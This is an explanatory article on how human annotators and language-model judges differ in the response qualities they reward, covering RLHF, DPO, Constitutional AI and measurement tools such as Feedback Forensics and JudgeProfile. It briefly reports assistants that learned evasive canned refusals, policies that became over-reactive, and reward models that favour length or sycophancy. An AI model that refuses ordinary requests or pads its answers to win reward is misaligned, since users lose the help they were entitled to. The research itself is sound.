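# How human annotators and language-model judges differ in the response qualities they reward

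## How pairwise preference labels are made and used

Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in stages. A language model first learns to continue text from an enormous collection of documents, which makes it fluent but not especially useful. Later stages train it to give the responses people want, largely through preference labels, each recording which of two responses to a prompt is better. Paid workers and volunteers supplied the early labels, but other language models increasingly supply them. The two sources agree often enough that developers use one in place of the other, but they don't reward exactly the same qualities, so an assistant's responses depend partly on which source labeled its training data.

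The basic unit is the preference pair, which *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes as a prompt, two model responses and an annotation that selects the better one. The annotation comes from either a human (a user, crowd worker or expert) or a model judge, which is a language model prompted to pick the better response or to score a single response.

In an invented example, a user asks why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Response A explains in three sentences that starch recrystallises more quickly in the cold. Response B gives the same explanation under four headings, adds storage tips and runs to 300 words. The annotator picks B, and the label records only that choice. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*, a binary choice conveys the direction of a preference but not its strength. The label also leaves out the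 reason, which could have been the tips, the headings or just the length.

### What a label is for

Pairwise preference labels are most often used to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a number for how good the response is. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking nine responses produces labels for 36 pairs. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could guess wrong.

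The reward model turns two scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 2.2. The difference of 1 translates into a predicted 73% chance that the annotator picks B. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winner, so it is 0.31 if the annotator picked B and 1.31 if the annotator picked A. Lowering the average loss over many pairs pushes winners' scores up and losers' scores down. It also moves the scores of similar responses. This lets the reward model grade responses that no annotator has seen, but it also causes most of the problems with reward models.

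The next step trains the assistant itself, which the literature calls the policy. The policy writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. With human labels underneath, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage and no human labels at all: the reward model did all of the grading. They also subtracted a penalty from each score,

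$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model before this stage and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Without it, the policy tends to drift towards responses that the reward model overrates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It scores a response as $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x))$, which measures how much more probable the response is under the policy than under the starting model. Training minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss on the labelled pairs. For the bread question, DPO raises the probability of B relative to A.

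Labels can also be used to rank finished models. If the two responses come from different assistants, each label can be treated as the result of a match, and enough matches produce a ranking. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) converted crowd workers' choices into scores on Elo, the chess rating system, in which only the differences between scores matter. On the usual chess scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

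### Replacing the annotator with a model

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. OpenAI screened and trained its contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of labels, and a developer that changes its criteria for a good response needs new ones. OpenAI's trained contractors also agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. When a single model with a single prompt does the labeling, fatigue doesn't affect the labels, and the developer can relabel the whole dataset after editing one sentence of the prompt.

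Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the RLHF pipeline but replaces the human annotator with a model judge. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a two-stage version of RLAIF in which the judge works from a short list of written principles called a constitution.

In the supervised stage, a model answers prompts that crowd workers or another model wrote to elicit harmful content. The same model then criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it, usually several times, and the developers fine-tune a fresh model on the rewrites. In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to each harmful prompt. A feedback model receives the conversation, one principle and the two responses as options (A) and (B). Under one principle, it should choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly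 person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair, which made the reward model more robust than using one principle throughout.

The labels were the probabilities that the feedback model gave to "(A)" and "(B)", so a pair might count as 80% for A and 20% for B. This worked much better than all-or-nothing labels. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before answering, it nearly always gave one option a probability close to 100%. Policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses, and limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped.

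In the original constitutional AI work, the feedback model labelled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness, while people supplied all 135,296 labels for helpfulness. Because the work was only partly RLAIF, it is limited evidence that AI feedback can replace human feedback in general.

### How a judge is prompted

Most judges outside constitutional AI get a more generic prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains an early and typical example. The judge receives an instruction to be impartial, the user's question, the two answers and a list of factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must write a short explanation, then output a code for A, B or a tie. Zheng and colleagues also tried one variant in which the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10 and another in which it sees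 a reference solution, which mostly helps with mathematics.

That list includes "depth" and "level of detail", and a longer answer tends to have more of both. The same prompt also contains an explicit instruction to ignore length, so a judge that picks response B in the bread example could be following the prompt or violating it.

The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, which the 2023 judges largely failed to follow. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate two answers to each of 80 questions, then showed each pair to a judge in both orders. A judge without position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, would give the same verdict both times.

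| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% |

Developers replaced all three models long ago, so these figures are not a guide to current judges. The test was also hard, because two answers from the same model are often about equally good and their order can then decide the verdict. But the result explains why it is now routine to run the judge twice with the answers swapped and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues treated a split verdict as a tie. Running the judge twice doubles the number of calls and leaves split pairs without a clear label.

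An alternative that takes less compute is to run the judge once per pair, with the responses in random order. Position bias still makes some labels wrong, but the errors are unrelated to the content of the responses, so they roughly cancel over a large dataset. Neither precaution reduces a bias toward long responses, because changing the order of the responses doesn't change their length.

### Four recurring datasets

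Much of the evidence on how people and judges differ comes from a few public collections of labels.

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type their own prompt, see responses from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It collected around 30,000 votes in its first month in 2023. Because voters wrote the prompts themselves, they don't have to guess what the user wanted, as OpenAI's contractors did. But nobody knows much about who the voters are or whether they checked the answers.

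MultiPref is the most useful of the four for a direct comparison because people and a model judge labelled the same pairs. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of roughly 10,000 pairs has two labels from experts, two from non-experts and one from the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the human labels came from 227 crowd workers. The workers also recorded whether their preference was clear or slight, and which response was more helpful, truthful and harmless. The dataset's weakness is that it has only one model judge, which is now more than two years old.

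PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations on controversial or value-laden topics, with extensive demographic details about the annotators, so researchers can use it to study how groups of people differ. AlpacaEval's human-labelled set is much smaller, at 648 pairs, but four people labelled each pair, so researchers can take the majority vote as the human answer and measure how often one person disagrees with the others.

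### Why an agreement rate is not enough

Counting how often a judge picks the same response as people do is an obvious but incomplete way to check it against any of these datasets. Two judges with the same agreement rate can lead to very different assistants when used in training.

Suppose people label 1,000 pairs, choosing the longer response in 500 and the shorter in 500, so length alone does not predict their choices. Two judges label the same pairs, and each agrees with people on 700. The first judge errs at random, so its 300 errors split evenly between pairs where people chose the longer response and pairs where they chose the shorter. The second errs only by choosing the longer response, so all 300 of its errors fall on pairs where people chose the shorter one.

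| | People | Judge that errs at random | Judge that errs towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the longer response, where people chose it (500 pairs) | 500 | 350 | 500 |
| Labels for the longer response, where people chose the shorter (500 pairs) | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Total labels for the longer response | 500 | 500 | 800 |
| Agreement with people | – | 700 | 700 |

In a Bradley–Terry reward model whose only input is which response is longer, the bonus for length is the log of the number of times the longer response won divided by the number of times it lost. This bonus is zero for both people and the random judge. For the second judge it is log(800/200), or about 1.4 points, which is more than the gap between the two bread responses above. Writing longer responses would earn a policy that bonus on every prompt.

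Random errors shrink the reward for accuracy. If people choose the more accurate response in 90% of pairs and the first judge reverses 30% of those choices at random, its labels favour the more accurate response in only 66% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), and the reward for accuracy falls from about 2.2 points to 0.7. Accuracy still earns a positive reward, though, and more labels make the estimate more precise. More labels from the second judge only make the reward model fit that judge's preference for long responses more closely, as if it were people's own preference.

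Simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that random labeling errors can have little effect on a model's accuracy. They trained small Bradley–Terry models on synthetic choices and got 77.7% accuracy on new pairs when every training choice was correct, against 76% to 77% when about 8% of the choices were wrong. But the simulated annotators mostly made mistakes when the two options were nearly equal, where a wrong label does little damage. Real annotators probably make more of their mistakes on pairs where one option is clearly better.

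In Anthropic's work before constitutional AI, crowd workers who had to choose the more harmless of two responses systematically favored evasive ones. The assistant learned to give canned replies such as "I can't answer that", and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues later told workers to prefer responses that explained the objection, but only in the tests that compared finished models. The older labels still favored evasive responses, and the reward models trained on them probably did too.

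The AI labels caused a similar problem. Policies trained for too long against the constitutional reward model became overly harsh, or told most people who sent a harmful prompt that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage over-reactive responses. This seemed to help, though they judged it only by reading the outputs. A developer can correct a bias in an AI judge much more easily than one in 100,000 human labels, but only if somebody notices it, and an agreement rate won't reveal it.

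## How human and model-judge labels are compared on the same pairs

A preference label records only which response won, so a researcher who wants to know which qualities an annotator rewards must also describe how the two responses differ. For the bread question, the description might be that B is longer and has headings, and that both responses are accurate. With such a description for every pair, the researcher can run the same calculation on the human labels and on the judge's labels. Because the prompts and responses are the same, any difference in the results comes from the labels.

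Since 2024, researchers have built at least five tools for comparing human and model-judge labels on the same pairs. The tools differ in how they choose which qualities to examine and how they quantify the comparison.

### Regression on a fixed list of properties

The simplest approach is to write the list of qualities in advance. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) drew up 29 properties and applied them to about 5,200 single-turn pairs from Chatbot Arena. They spread the pairs over ten kinds of request, such as code, advice and creative writing, and added 400 prompts that automatic filters had flagged as unsafe. The human label was the user's original vote. The judges were 32 language models from 2023. Each was given a one-line question about which response better addressed the query. Its label was whichever of "A" or "B" it gave the higher probability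 as the next word, averaged over both orders of the two responses. The study excluded Claude and Gemini because they did not return these probabilities.

Of the 29 properties, 21 apply to any response, such as its clarity, politeness, length and whether it admits limits. Five apply only to certain prompts. For example, a response can support the user's stance only if the user expressed one, which happened in 388 prompts. The last three are the absence of minor, moderate and severe errors. Length is a word count, but GPT-4-Turbo supplied everything else. It rated most properties from 0 to 3 and listed each response's errors using a reference answer it had written itself.

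The next step reduces each pair of ratings to a comparison. If A has a higher rating than B for clarity, the clarity entry for that pair is +1. If A's rating is lower, the entry is −1, and if the ratings are equal it is 0. Length only counts when the shorter response has fewer than 70% of the longer one's words. A logistic regression then predicts the label from the 29 entries:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{29} \alpha_i \phi_i\right)$$

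Here $\phi_i$ is the entry for property $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. The formula is again Bradley–Terry, but the score difference comes from named properties instead of a neural network. Li and colleagues report $\sigma(\alpha_i)$, which they call the degree of preference. It is the chance that a response wins if it does better on property $i$ and the two responses tie on everything else, so 50% means indifference to that property.

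Suppose an annotator has a weight of 0.8 for avoiding severe errors and 0.4 for length. These weights correspond to degrees of preference of 69% and 60%. If response A has fewer severe errors but response B is longer, the chance that the annotator prefers A is σ(0.8 − 0.4), or 60%.

The regression is Bayesian: it starts from a prior distribution over the weights and updates it with the data. The prior is a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 0.1, which gives each weight less than a 1% chance of falling beyond ±0.5. A prior this narrow is sensible with 29 properties and only about 400 pairs for most kinds of request, since some properties would otherwise look important by luck. But it also keeps a property on which responses rarely differ near 50%, even if annotators care about it a lot.

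Li and colleagues fitted a separate model for each annotator and kind of request. On average, the models predicted 78% of the human choices and 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's. One likely reason for the gap is that the human labels pool votes from many users who disagree with each other, while the judge is a single model. This inconsistency shrinks the weights, so a smaller human weight could mean that people care less about the property or that their votes are noisier. The order of the weights within one annotator is more reliable, because the noise shrinks all of them together.

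### Finding qualities that nobody listed

A fixed list can't reveal a preference that its writers didn't think of. *Inverse Constitutional AI* starts from the labels instead. Constitutional AI goes from a list of principles to labels, and Findeis and colleagues run this in reverse by looking for the list that would lead a model judge to reproduce the labels they already have:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(\ell,\ \ell_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

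In this formula, $\ell$ is the original set of labels, $\ell_M(c)$ is the set that model $M$ produces when it follows constitution $c$, and agreement is the percentage of labels that match between the two sets. The constitution can have at most $n$ principles, which keeps it short enough for a person to read.

Nobody can search through every possible constitution, so the algorithm approximates the objective in five steps:

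1. A language model reads one pair with its label and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair, by default with two different prompts.
2. An embedding model converts each principle into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups principles whose numbers are similar. This puts near-duplicates together.
3. The algorithm keeps one randomly chosen principle from each group.
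4. A language model goes back through the pairs and decides, for each principle, whether it favours the first response, favours the second or is not relevant. Comparing these decisions with the labels gives a count of correct and incorrect predictions per principle.
5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to reconstruct the labels or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect predictions and returns the top $n$.

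The last two steps matter most, since removing them made the constitutions worse on every dataset Findeis and colleagues tried. Removing the steps that deal with duplicates had mixed effects. It helped on two of the four datasets, perhaps because repeating a principle makes a model more likely to follow it when it otherwise might not.

There is also some direct evidence that the method finds the right principles. Findeis and colleagues made up sets of 30 pairs with known rules. In one set, the rules were to prefer cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. The constitutions often came close to the true rules. This is a fairly easy test, since each set had only three rules with ten pairs for each, but it shows that the algorithm can recover preferences that a language model wouldn't have by default.

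The objective applies to the constitution as a whole, but the algorithm tests principles one at a time. Several of the top principles might be versions of "prefer the longer response", so the later ones would add very little. An optional extra round of clustering reduces this problem. More seriously, many different constitutions can explain the same labels about equally well. A researcher who extracts one constitution from human labels and another from a judge's labels therefore can't treat every difference between them as a difference in preferences.

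A safer method is to fix one list of principles and test it against both sets of labels. Findeis and colleagues did something similar to look for biases in human data. They generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs, picked the suspicious ones by hand and tested those on about 13,000 labels from three datasets.

Even so, this approach only tests explanations that a language model proposes. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, look for differences between responses first and describe them afterwards. They took 27,734 pairs with human labels, leaving out prompts with an objectively correct answer, and had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge them. An embedding model turned each response into 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few active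 features at a time, then learned 32 features of the difference between the two responses. GPT-5.1 described each feature after reading the five pairs where it was most active, and 18 descriptions passed a check by GPT-5-mini on 100 other pairs. For each feature, a logistic regression predicts the label from the feature's sign and the difference in word count. The feature's length-controlled win-rate difference is the average change in the predicted chance of winning when the sign flips from negative to positive and the word counts stay fixed. The main text describes the other features as held constant too, but the formula in the appendix only controls for length, so a feature's win-rate difference can still include the effects of other features that tend to accompany it. The features also leave much of the variation in the judges' labels unexplained, predicting them with a score of 0.61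 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Strength: agreement with one trait at a time

*Feedback Forensics* builds on the testing step of *Inverse Constitutional AI*, but its main experiments use a fixed list of 40 traits so that the results are comparable across datasets. Gemini-2.5-Flash reads each pair and, for each trait, picks the response that shows it more or declares the trait irrelevant. Findeis and colleagues then measure how closely these picks match the preference labels:

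$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Relevance is the share of all pairs where Gemini picked one response over the other. Cohen's kappa, $\kappa$, measures agreement beyond chance on those pairs by comparing the observed rate of agreement, $p_o$, with the rate that chance would produce, $p_e$. Researchers usually estimate $p_e$ from how often each annotator picks A or B. Findeis and colleagues instead fix it at 0.5, because the toolkit shuffles the order of the responses before Gemini sees them.

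Suppose Gemini marks one response as providing more examples in 800 of 1,000 pairs, so the relevance is 0.80. People chose the response with more examples in 480 of those 800 pairs, so $p_o$ is 0.60 and kappa is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.20. The strength is 0.20 × 0.80, or 0.16. If people had chosen that response in 320 of the 800 pairs, the strength would be −0.16, meaning that they more often chose the response with fewer examples.

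The trait matched the human choice 480 times and failed to match it 320 times, so a quicker way to get the same 0.16 is to divide the difference of 160 by the 1,000 pairs. When chance is fixed at 50%, strength is therefore the score that *Inverse Constitutional AI* uses to rank its principles, divided by the number of pairs.

To compare human annotators with a model judge, the researcher repeats the calculation on the judge's labels. The second row below shows the result for an invented judge on the same pairs, and the third shows a rare trait that decides the human choice whenever it applies.

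| Labels and trait | Pairs where the trait applies | Matches | Kappa | Relevance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, more examples | 800 | 480 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Judge, more examples | 800 | 560 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| People, a rare trait | 160 | 160 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The first and third rows have the same strength but describe very different preferences. People slightly prefer examples across most prompts, while the rare trait always wins but usually doesn't come up. In the Chatbot Arena data, for example, more inappropriate language has a kappa of 0.70, but it applies to only about 1% of pairs and its strength rounds to zero. Strength is a reasonable way to summarise a dataset, but it is less useful for predicting what a trained assistant will do on the few prompts where a rare quality matters. For that purpose, kappa and relevance are better read separately.

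Strength values are at least repeatable. MultiPref has duplicate human labels, so Findeis and colleagues calculated each value twice for each group, experts and non-experts, and the two results never differed by more than 0.02. Gaps of about that size between people and a judge on this dataset could easily be noise.

The bigger weakness is that strength measures each trait separately. If longer responses usually contain more examples, an annotator who only cares about length will also produce a positive strength for examples. Li and colleagues used a regression to try to separate the traits' effects.

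### Adding one quality to a response

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) create the differences between paired responses themselves, whereas the methods described so far use existing pairs. They study length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 prompts for each. The prompts for length, structure and jargon come from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated prompts that express an opinion, because a response can hardly flatter a view the user hasn't given. The prompts for vagueness are questions about language-processing research, where a specific answer should clearly be better.

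GPT-4o first writes an ordinary response and then rewrites it to add the quality, for instance by making it longer. A third step rewrites the longer version to make it shorter again. The comparison uses only the two rewrites, because rewriting can also change the tone or tidy up the grammar. If only one response in the pair had been rewritten, those side effects would look like effects of length.

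Four reward models and three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then evaluated the pairs. For pair $i$, let $j_i$ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the quality and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ record the choice of the human majority in the same way. The two measures are

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i, \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |j_i - h_i|$$

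Skew is how often the model prefers the version with more of the quality, and it is naturally compared with the same rate for people. Miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority disagree. If a judge and the human majority each prefer the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs, their skews are identical, but the miscalibration could be anywhere from 0% to 80%, depending on how many of those 60 pairs they have in common.

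This design gets much closer to cause and effect than the others when the edits change only what they are supposed to change, but some edits change more. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length, the short response says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it adds information and some jargon as well as words. For vagueness, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to make one version broad and the other deeper on a single point, which changes the substance of the answer by design. The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying mistake, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, the pairs for structure are less controlled than they look.

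The human labels are fairly noisy too. Three crowd workers judged each pair for four of the qualities, and three of the paper's authors judged the pairs for vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement among the workers on length, after dropping ties and fully split votes. Their formula gives 100% to a unanimous vote and 67% to a two-to-one vote, so agreement can't fall below 67%. The 71.9% therefore implies that only about 16% of the length pairs had a unanimous vote. Three people flipping coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, although the option of answering "tie" makes unanimity rarer here. For vagueness, 57% of the pairs had a unanimous vote.

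Noise in the human majority vote raises a judge's measured miscalibration. If the majority were no better than a coin flip, every judge would have an expected miscalibration of 50%, however good it was. Skew is easier to interpret, because random votes only pull the human rate towards 50%. But with 100 pairs per quality, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

### Checking the model that scores the attributes

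In all five instruments, a language model supplies most of the descriptions or writes the edits. This makes it practical to study thousands of pairs, but it also means that the assessment of language models' judgement depends partly on a language model. Findeis (2026) notes in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* that new evaluation techniques introduce new biases. Close comparisons with people have revealed some such biases in two of these instruments.

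For the regression on 29 properties, four of the paper's authors reviewed GPT-4-Turbo's work on 50 pairs. They agreed with 93.1% of its ratings for the general properties and with 85.1% of the errors it reported. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the reviewers saw each rating and decided whether to accept it, which is more lenient than rating the response from scratch. Some properties are also so rare that agreement is almost automatic. The average rating for humour was 0.08 out of 3, so a model that always answered 0 would rarely be wrong. The sample had only six responses for checking whether GPT-4-Turbo could recognise support for the user's stance, and the reviewers agreed with it on five.

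Findeis and colleagues ran a stricter test of the *Feedback Forensics* annotator. One of them labelled 100 pairs for ten traits without seeing the model's answers. In the setup used for their experiments, Gemini-2.5-Flash picked the same response as this person 86% of the time on average, counting only pairs where both considered the trait relevant. Agreement varied widely between traits. If the person was right and Gemini's mistakes were random, a trait's kappa would be multiplied by $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the rate of agreement on that trait. The last column below applies this to a true kappa of 0.50.

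| Trait | Gemini and the person picked the same response | A true kappa of 0.50 would appear as |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | 100% | 0.50 |
| More concise | 91% | 0.41 |
| More verbose | 90% | 0.40 |
| More structured formatting | 88% | 0.38 |
| More polite | 82% | 0.32 |
| More confident | 80% | 0.30 |
| More factually correct | 61% | 0.11 |

These numbers are rough because they rest on one person's labels, and some traits applied to only a small part of the 100 pairs. But they suggest that strengths for factual correctness and verbosity are not on the same scale. A dataset could reward both equally and still appear to reward verbosity almost four times as much. GPT-5-mini did much better on factual correctness, with 89% agreement when the label required a unanimous result over several runs, but Findeis and colleagues chose Gemini because it was cheaper.

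The same test casts doubt on some earlier results from *Inverse Constitutional AI*, which used GPT-4o-mini to look for biases across datasets. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the person on only 48% of choices about factual correctness and 57% of choices about confidence. Its results on length are more believable, since it agreed on 90% of choices about verbosity.

Comparing the same trait across people and a judge avoids part of this problem, because random mistakes shrink both numbers by the same factor. But the mistakes may not be random. In the work by Li and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo both rated the properties and acted as a judge. Suppose it wrongly flags a correct date in response A as a severe error. As a judge, it is then likely to pick B. A user who knows the date picks A, and the regression counts that vote as evidence that people tolerate severe errors. Any mistake the rater and the judge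 share makes the judge look more careful and people less careful. Using a rater from a different company should help, though not completely, since models from different companies can also share mistakes.

### Correlated attributes and unknown reasons

Even if every quality were scored perfectly, good qualities tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 pairs, the longer response also has more examples. Only the other 50 pairs can show which of the two matters. If people choose the longer response in 30 of those, the estimate is 60% with a margin of error of about 14 points, which is compatible with either a strong preference for length or a slight preference for examples. Holding other attributes equal in a regression doesn't add the missing information. Li and colleagues also assume that each property has its own separate effect, so their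 model can't represent an annotator who likes long responses only when they are accurate.

Measurement error makes this worse. A word count is exact, but a model makes mistakes when it rates how informative a response is. When two attributes are correlated, a regression tends to overstate the effect of the one measured more accurately. Some of the apparent preference for length could therefore be a preference for thoroughness that the ratings failed to capture.

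Findeis and colleagues found that the responses Gemini labelled more factually correct also tended to be those it labelled longer, more confident and better formatted. Better responses may tend to have all of these qualities. Gemini may also sometimes label a response more accurate because it is confident and well formatted, in which case a preference for formatting would show up as a preference for accuracy.

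Finally, an attribute that predicts the labels may not be the reason for them. Some of the constitutions extracted from AlpacaEval contain a principle that favours verbose or redundant responses, but Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed it. The correlation still matters for training, because a reward model can learn to reward redundancy whether or not anybody wanted it. Understanding the annotators, however, requires knowing the reasons for their choices. Controlled edits come closest to identifying those reasons, since they show that adding a quality changes the choice, but they can't show why. None of the five instruments can distinguish an annotator who misses an error from one who sees it and doesn't mind. A further instrument, JudgeProfile, is based on that distinction.

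## Whether humans and judges notice different things or weigh them differently

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons why annotators pick different responses. Perception is how an annotator compares the responses on each attribute, and prioritisation is how much each attribute influences the final choice. Giving people sources and more time should change their labels if they overlook errors, but it won't if they see the errors and choose the response anyway.

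### An invented example

Suppose response A has fewer errors, while response B is longer and supports the user's view. People and a judge both notice these differences but give them different weights. The sum of the weights gives the chance that A wins, as in the regression by Li and colleagues.

| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors (favours A) | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| Greater length (favours B) | −0.3 | −0.4 |
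| Support for the user's view (favours B) | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Sum | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| Chance that A wins | 47.5% | 67% |

People very slightly prefer B and the judge clearly prefers A, although nobody in this example has missed anything.

But a difference in perception can produce the same numbers. When two responses differ only in their errors, the judge's weight of 1.2 means it picks the more accurate one 77% of the time. People who care about errors just as much but overlook them in half of the pairs would pick the more accurate response 77% of the time when they notice the errors and 50% of the time when they don't, or 63% overall. A regression on their labels would give errors a weight of about 0.55, almost the same as the 0.5 in the table.

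Preference labels alone, including those in MultiPref, can't show whether humans and judges notice different things or weigh them differently. A researcher also has to ask each annotator which response has more errors.

### How often judges agree about the responses

Cao and colleagues studied this kind of question, though mostly in judges rather than people. They gave 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets to 21 language models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate calls, said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as warmth, verbosity and factual accuracy. Having more of an attribute didn't necessarily make a response better.

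The judges answered every attribute question twice, once with the responses in each order, for a total of 182.7 million calls. An answer counted only if the judge named the same response both times. Two small Qwen models named whichever response came second about 80% of the time, so the main analysis leaves them out. None of the judges is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so the results may not apply to the judges in most other studies of human and model preferences.

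Two judges that chose different overall winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons that counted, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus". In one example, a user asks for the best home workout routine. Response A advises seeing a doctor and a trainer because people's needs differ, while response B lists exercises. The 19 judges split 8–11 on which was better, but all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found A more insightful.

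This is a striking result, but it depends heavily on which answers count:

| Attribute comparisons between 19 judges | Consistent in both orders | One order only |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the judges chose the same winner | 91.9% | 78.5% |
| Agreement when they chose different winners | 85.9% | 69.5% |
| Comparisons that count when they chose different winners | 22.0% | 48.0% |

Requiring consistent answers removes most of the close calls, and judges agree more on the clear differences that remain. The overall choices couldn't be filtered this way because each judge made them only once. Without the filter, two judges agreed on 76.5% of attribute comparisons and 76.7% of overall choices on the same pairs, so the apparent higher agreement on attributes disappeared. The safer conclusion is that judges with different favourites usually agree about differences that are clear to both, but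 often disagree about whether there is a clear difference.

### Judges disagree most about correctness

The average also hides large differences between attributes. The figures below include all 21 judges.

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners | Comparisons that count, different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% | 44.4% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% | 5.0% |
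| Hallucination rate | 88.8% | 89.2% | 13.6% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% | 14.8% |

The 64.2% agreement on factual accuracy is weak, since two judges answering at random would agree half the time. The overall average is higher partly because it pools all the comparisons that count, and more than four times as many of these are about verbosity as about final-answer correctness. Judges also tend to agree less on the attributes that matter most to their choices. When Cao and colleagues ranked the 87 attributes by the size of their weights, agreement between judges who picked different winners averaged 87.1% in the bottom quarter and 76.8% in the top quarter.

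There are two plausible explanations for the drop on correctness. If judges give correctness a lot of weight, disagreeing about which answer is right will often lead them to choose different winners, so such disagreements will be common among pairs with different winners. Alternatively, a judge that prefers a response for its style might rate it as more accurate because of that preference. Asking about accuracy and preference in separate calls makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the same model answers both questions.

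The high agreement on hallucination rate looks odd next to this, since a response with fewer made-up facts should usually be more accurate. The response the judges picked as more factually accurate matched the datasets' own labels about 74% of the time, but the one they picked as containing less hallucination matched only 55% of the time. Perhaps the judges partly treat a response with many specific claims as containing more hallucination, whether or not the claims are false. Agreement among judges is not evidence that they are right, and nobody checked their attribute answers against the facts.

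### Stable weights that differ between judges

Cao and colleagues estimated how each judge prioritised the 87 attributes by fitting a logistic regression that predicted its overall choices from its own answers on those attributes. When they fitted the weights separately on two halves of the data, the reliability of the weights was between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 means perfectly repeatable. The average correlation of the weights between different judges was only 0.609.

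Noise in the estimates can't explain much of that gap. In simulations where all 19 judges had identical true weights, the estimated weights still had an average correlation of 0.944. Differences in perception don't seem to explain it either. When every judge's regression used the judges' majority answers about the attributes, the average correlation was 0.575, and the regressions predicted the judges' choices almost as well as before (82.0% compared with 82.2%).

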